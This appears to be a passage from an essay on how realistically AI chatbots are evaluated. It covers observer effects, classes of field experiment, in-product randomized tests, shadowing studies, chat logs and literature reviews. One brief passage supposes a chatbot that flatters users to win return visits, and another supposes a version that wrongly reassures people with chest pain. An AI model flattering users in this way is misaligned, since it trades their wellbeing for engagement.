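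Pooling the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave an odds ratio of 1.17. At that ratio, if half of a group would do something when nobody was studying them, about 54% would do it as participants. The five randomized trials among the 14 gave a ratio of 1.06, with a confidence interval that includes no effect. McCambridge and colleagues urge caution about these averages because the studies varied widely, and they doubt that there is a single Hawthorne effect.

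The evidence from medical consultations is mixed. According to *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, earlier studies generally found that health workers followed better practice when someone watched them. Most of those studies compared behaviour before and after the observer arrived, so something else could have caused the change. McCambridge and colleagues cite three controlled studies of health professionals that found no effect. It would therefore be rash to attribute the results at the Nairobi clinics to observation.

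Taking part can influence people in other ways. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* mentions signing a consent form and disappointment at being put in the control group. Disappointment may be one reason developers in METR's second trial left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI. A questionnaire can also make people think about something for the first time. The survey of 800 chatbot users changed some of the accounts it was about to measure.

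Experiments in economics give clearer examples of people acting differently when they know they are being studied. Levitt and List (2008), in *Field Experiments in Economics*, describe a series in which buyers offered a price and sellers chose the quality of the goods. Sellers who knew they were in an experiment gave better goods for higher offers, but price and quality had little relationship when dealers in an ordinary market didn't know they were being studied. In another study, people who had never given to certain charities gave them 75% of the money they received in a laboratory.

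Those experiments measured generosity, so their figures don't transfer directly to chatbots. But a student who knows researchers will read his chats also has a reason to look conscientious, and might check an answer he would normally copy.

Asking for consent also changes who takes part, and the resulting bias can run in either direction. The survey of chatbot accounts probably lost people who were less comfortable with such accounts, while METR's second trial lost some of the developers who expected the most from AI.

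People in the comparison group can also find their own substitute for what researchers are testing, which causes what Levitt and List call substitution bias. For example, a clinician assigned to work without AI Consult could ask a chatbot on her phone. The trial would then understate the difference between having AI and having none.

Many tests also assign participants a question in place of a need of their own. Someone with a bad headache has probably wondered about the cause, taken a painkiller and decided how worried to be before opening a chatbot, while a participant given a written scenario has done none of this. The absence of stakes can have a large effect on its own. In baseball card auctions that Levitt and List describe, hypothetical bids averaged about three times as high as real ones.

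### What it would take for nobody to notice the test

Economists have a useful classification for such differences. Harrison and List (2004), in *Field Experiments*, name six factors that bring an experiment closer to or further from the field: the people, the information they bring, the goods, the task or trading rules, the stakes and the surroundings. From these they derive a scale that starts with the conventional laboratory experiment, in which, as Jason Collins blog's *Types of experiments* explains, students typically do an abstract task under imposed rules. Three classes of field experiment follow:

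| Class | What participants do | Nearest example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artefactual field experiment | A laboratory-style task, but the participants come from the population of interest | ChatBench |
| Framed field experiment | A task with the goods, stakes or information of the field, and participants know about the experiment | METR's 2025 trial |
| Natural field experiment | What they would do anyway, without knowing about the experiment | The shopping site's A/B test |

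By this classification, most of what AI researchers call field evaluation is at best a framed field experiment.

A natural field experiment on a chatbot would have to run inside the product. The company would give a randomly chosen share of users a different model or memory setting. Those users would see no consent form, survey or notice, and the researchers would rely on records the product already keeps. Users couldn't react to being studied because they wouldn't know about it. Levitt and List add that people can't opt out of such an experiment, so it would avoid the problem METR had when developers withheld tasks.

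But people who can't opt out of a test also can't refuse its risks. If the new version is more likely to reassure people with chest pain, the research will endanger some users who have never heard of it.

Secrecy also limits what researchers can measure. A chat record doesn't show whether the person with the headache reached a hospital. To find out, researchers would have to either reveal the study by asking or search medical records without permission.

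A company could ask users to agree in advance that it may vary the product for research, without telling them when or how. Knowing that they might be in an experiment at some point would probably distract them less than a screen recorder. This general consent wouldn't justify giving people advice that the company has reason to think is dangerous.

*Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes another compromise, the shadowing study, in which evaluators see a system's output for real cases but nobody acts on it. A hospital could compare a model's recommendations with what its doctors decided for the same patients, without endangering anyone. The cases would be authentic, but the study couldn't show whether doctors would follow good advice or notice bad advice.

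### Why observing ordinary use isn't enough

Researchers could also study how people use a product without changing it. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, consider chat logs unmatched for realism and scale, and note that a large log can contain rare events that a controlled study would miss. But outsiders can seldom get the logs, and causes are hard to establish from them.

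Logs also often lack a known right answer. Suppose a woman describes her headache, reads the reply and closes the app. A doctor who reads the log can judge whether the advice was sensible given what she wrote, but can't tell what was wrong with her. The health study used artificial scenarios, but the researchers knew which conditions were relevant.

The other missing element is a comparison group. Ibrahim and colleagues want to know about harms that build up over many conversations, such as emotional dependence, and they cite research that paired ChatGPT logs with repeated surveys of the same users' well-being. The surveys add an outcome that the logs don't contain, but if the heaviest users are also the loneliest, it would be unclear whether the chatbot isolated them or lonely people talk to it more.

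Differences between groups of users are just as easy to misread. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from NIST's tests of face recognition. The systems failed to match two photos of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people, but the time between the two photos also differed between the groups, which may explain the gap. Similarly, if a chatbot's conversations with nurses go worse than those with teachers, the nurses may just be asking harder questions.

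A platform's own randomized product tests come closest to solving these problems, because users come for their own reasons and are randomly assigned a version. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) gives the example of an online firm that tries different ways of presenting information to see how people respond, but cautions that natural field experiments don't work easily for every topic.

Outsiders seldom see the results of such tests. Barocas and colleagues observe that few well-known evaluations of how systems perform for different groups come from the teams that built those systems, perhaps because companies don't usually publish theirs. Arena is a partial exception. It publishes the ranking from Agent Arena, but its visitors are using a site that exists to compare models.

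Publishing more of these tests would help, but companies design them to answer their own questions, such as which version brings users back. A chatbot that flatters people might get more return visits. Random assignment would show that the flattering version caused the increase, but not that users were better off.

### The case against realism for its own sake

A benchmark gives every model the same questions under the same conditions. In a field study, the users, tasks and product may all change along the way, which makes it harder to say why one system did better. Jabbour and colleagues say that others can reproduce and compare the results of laboratory tests, but they propose tailoring tests in the wild to a particular use. Barocas and colleagues add that testing a system where it is used can be expensive, may be impossible for outsiders, and often can't isolate one component.

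Anyone can run the MedQA benchmark on a new model, but researchers may not be able to repeat a field test, as METR found when it tried to follow up its 2025 trial.

Harrison and List warn that laboratory conditions that seem controlled may be uncontrolled if they are artificial to the participant. ChatBench's ban on pasting questions is a likely example.

Holding conditions constant can also hide failures. Barocas and colleagues point out that poor lighting hurts face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test that uses only good lighting won't show this difference. A test that uses only complete, well-written questions could likewise hide a chatbot's failures with people who write vaguely.

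Researchers can combine different kinds of experiment. Levitt and List describe a study of a market in which a natural field experiment showed that traders from minorities received worse offers than other traders. Several explanations fitted this result, including prejudice and poorer bargaining. More controlled experiments with people from the same market pointed to statistical discrimination, in which traders judge a person by what they believe about that person's group. Similarly, a school trial can reveal that students ignore an AI tutor, and a smaller controlled study can test possible reasons.

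Combining methods also reduces the cost. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using experiments with people to establish that a particular model behaviour affects them, for example that a manipulative phrase changes their decisions. Testers can then search for that behaviour automatically in new models. As with Liao and Xiao's cheaper tests, someone has to recheck the link between the behaviour and its effect from time to time.

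Privacy is harder to deal with. A company can run tests on private conversations and publish only the totals, but outsiders then have to trust its figures. Giving outsiders the conversations would let them check the figures but would compromise users' privacy. Embedding outside testers in the company limits how many people see the data, but the testers still see private conversations.

A more basic objection is that "realistic" means nothing until someone specifies which reality. Holleman and colleagues trace this objection to a dispute at the end of the 19th century. The psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pushing a latch, and timed their escapes. A critic named Mills objected that cats can't act naturally in small enclosures. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without saying what was unsuitable about them.

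Holleman and colleagues think many current calls for ecological validity are flawed because the term has no agreed criteria, so a researcher can accuse almost any experiment of lacking it. In their own field, which studies how people look at one another, some researchers speak of "real-world" social attention. Holleman and colleagues would rather read about attention in specific situations, such as baking a cake, sitting in a waiting room or visiting a garage sale, because people may behave differently in each.

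They favour Brunswik's "representative design", in which researchers first state the conditions to which their results should apply and then explain how the experiment represents them. The objection applies to language models too. If a newsroom uses a script to run one fixed prompt over thousands of public reports, its authentic use is a script calling a bare model. An offline test on a sample of those reports would be highly realistic, and adding memories or a chatty user would make it less so. The same kind of test leaves out almost everything that matters when someone asks about chest pain at night. A "No" in the table is therefore a fault only if the missing feature belongs to the situation the test is supposed to represent.

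The better proposals already answer much of this objection. De Vries and colleagues asked researchers to start with a particular group of people and a task they need help with, and the journalists' notebooks state the circumstances they cover. In *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* (2020), Holleman and colleagues also support the overall goal of studying the brain in everyday conditions, though they correct how its advocates use Brunswik's terms.

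A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case because people use it for almost anything, so its maker can't name one target situation. Brunswik would sample the situations. OpenAI's replays come close to this by drawing messages at random from recent conversations, which gives them a definite target, the recent ChatGPT use of people who let the company use their data. The replays represent what those users typed much better than what happened to the users afterwards.

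Researchers can also give the vague term "ecological validity" a measurable definition. Specialists who assess people with brain injuries or other cognitive problems often define it as how well a clinical test predicts a patient's difficulties with everyday tasks such as cooking or shopping. By that standard, a customer service benchmark would be ecologically valid if its scores predicted how often real customers got their problems solved, even if its questions looked artificial.

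### How often researchers heed the calls

Three reviews give an idea of how often researchers test systems with people or in real settings, though each counts something different.

For *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues collected more than 200 safety evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. They searched academic databases, the websites of policy organisations and the technical documents of major models, followed citations and invited submissions. They sorted the evaluations by whether each measured a model's output, its effects on people who interact with it, or its wider effects on society.

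Most evaluations looked only at output, and few covered either of the other two. Studies of people or society were more common for some risks, such as economic harm and loss of personal autonomy. Weidinger and colleagues report that fewer than 6% of evaluations consider human interaction, a figure that has the same cut-off date and may come from this collection. Rauh and colleagues suggest that access partly explains the imbalance. Anyone can send prompts to a commercial model through its API, but few outsiders can study its users.

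*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 papers that one would expect to come closer to authentic use, because each introduced a system for people to use. The papers were found by searching titles and abstracts from leading conferences on human-computer interaction and language processing between January 2022 and September 2024. Only two of the 39 deployed their systems in the real world. In one, participants used the system in their daily lives for three days, and in the other, members of the public used it for more than six months.

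Most of the other studies that evaluated more than a system's internal performance were controlled experiments with a set task. Only five of the 39 papers had more than 30 participants. Twenty of the 21 papers on human-computer interaction included some test of usefulness in practice, compared with 10 of the 18 on language processing. Ma and colleagues left out medical journals and education conferences, where deployment may be more common.

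In *Incentives Of EdTech*, Gaudeau, O'Driscoll and colleagues (2026) reviewed 204 papers on educational language technology from 2024 and 2025. They took 160 from two specialist workshops and 44 from larger conferences, sampling where there were too many to read. Three researchers each spent about 45 minutes on a paper. They first coded the same 25 papers and agreed in every case on whether the system had reached real users.

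Only 9.8% of the 204 papers reported a genuine deployment, while 79.4% presented systems or models that never reached real users. Gaudeau and colleagues don't consider this a failing in itself, since basic research can come before deployment. They are more concerned that papers on undeployed systems seldom discuss which schools might use them, who would have to be involved or what could go wrong.

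These percentages don't form a trend, because the reviews cover different kinds of work and none of them includes papers from 2026. The reviews also miss companies' unpublished product tests. Deployment alone doesn't make a good evaluation, since a paper can report that hundreds of pupils used a tutor without measuring what the pupils learned.

The education review also shows that researchers rarely involve the people they write about. Of the 97 papers that mentioned teachers, 26 included them in the research, most often to label data. Of the 170 that mentioned learners, 38 included them, usually as test subjects.
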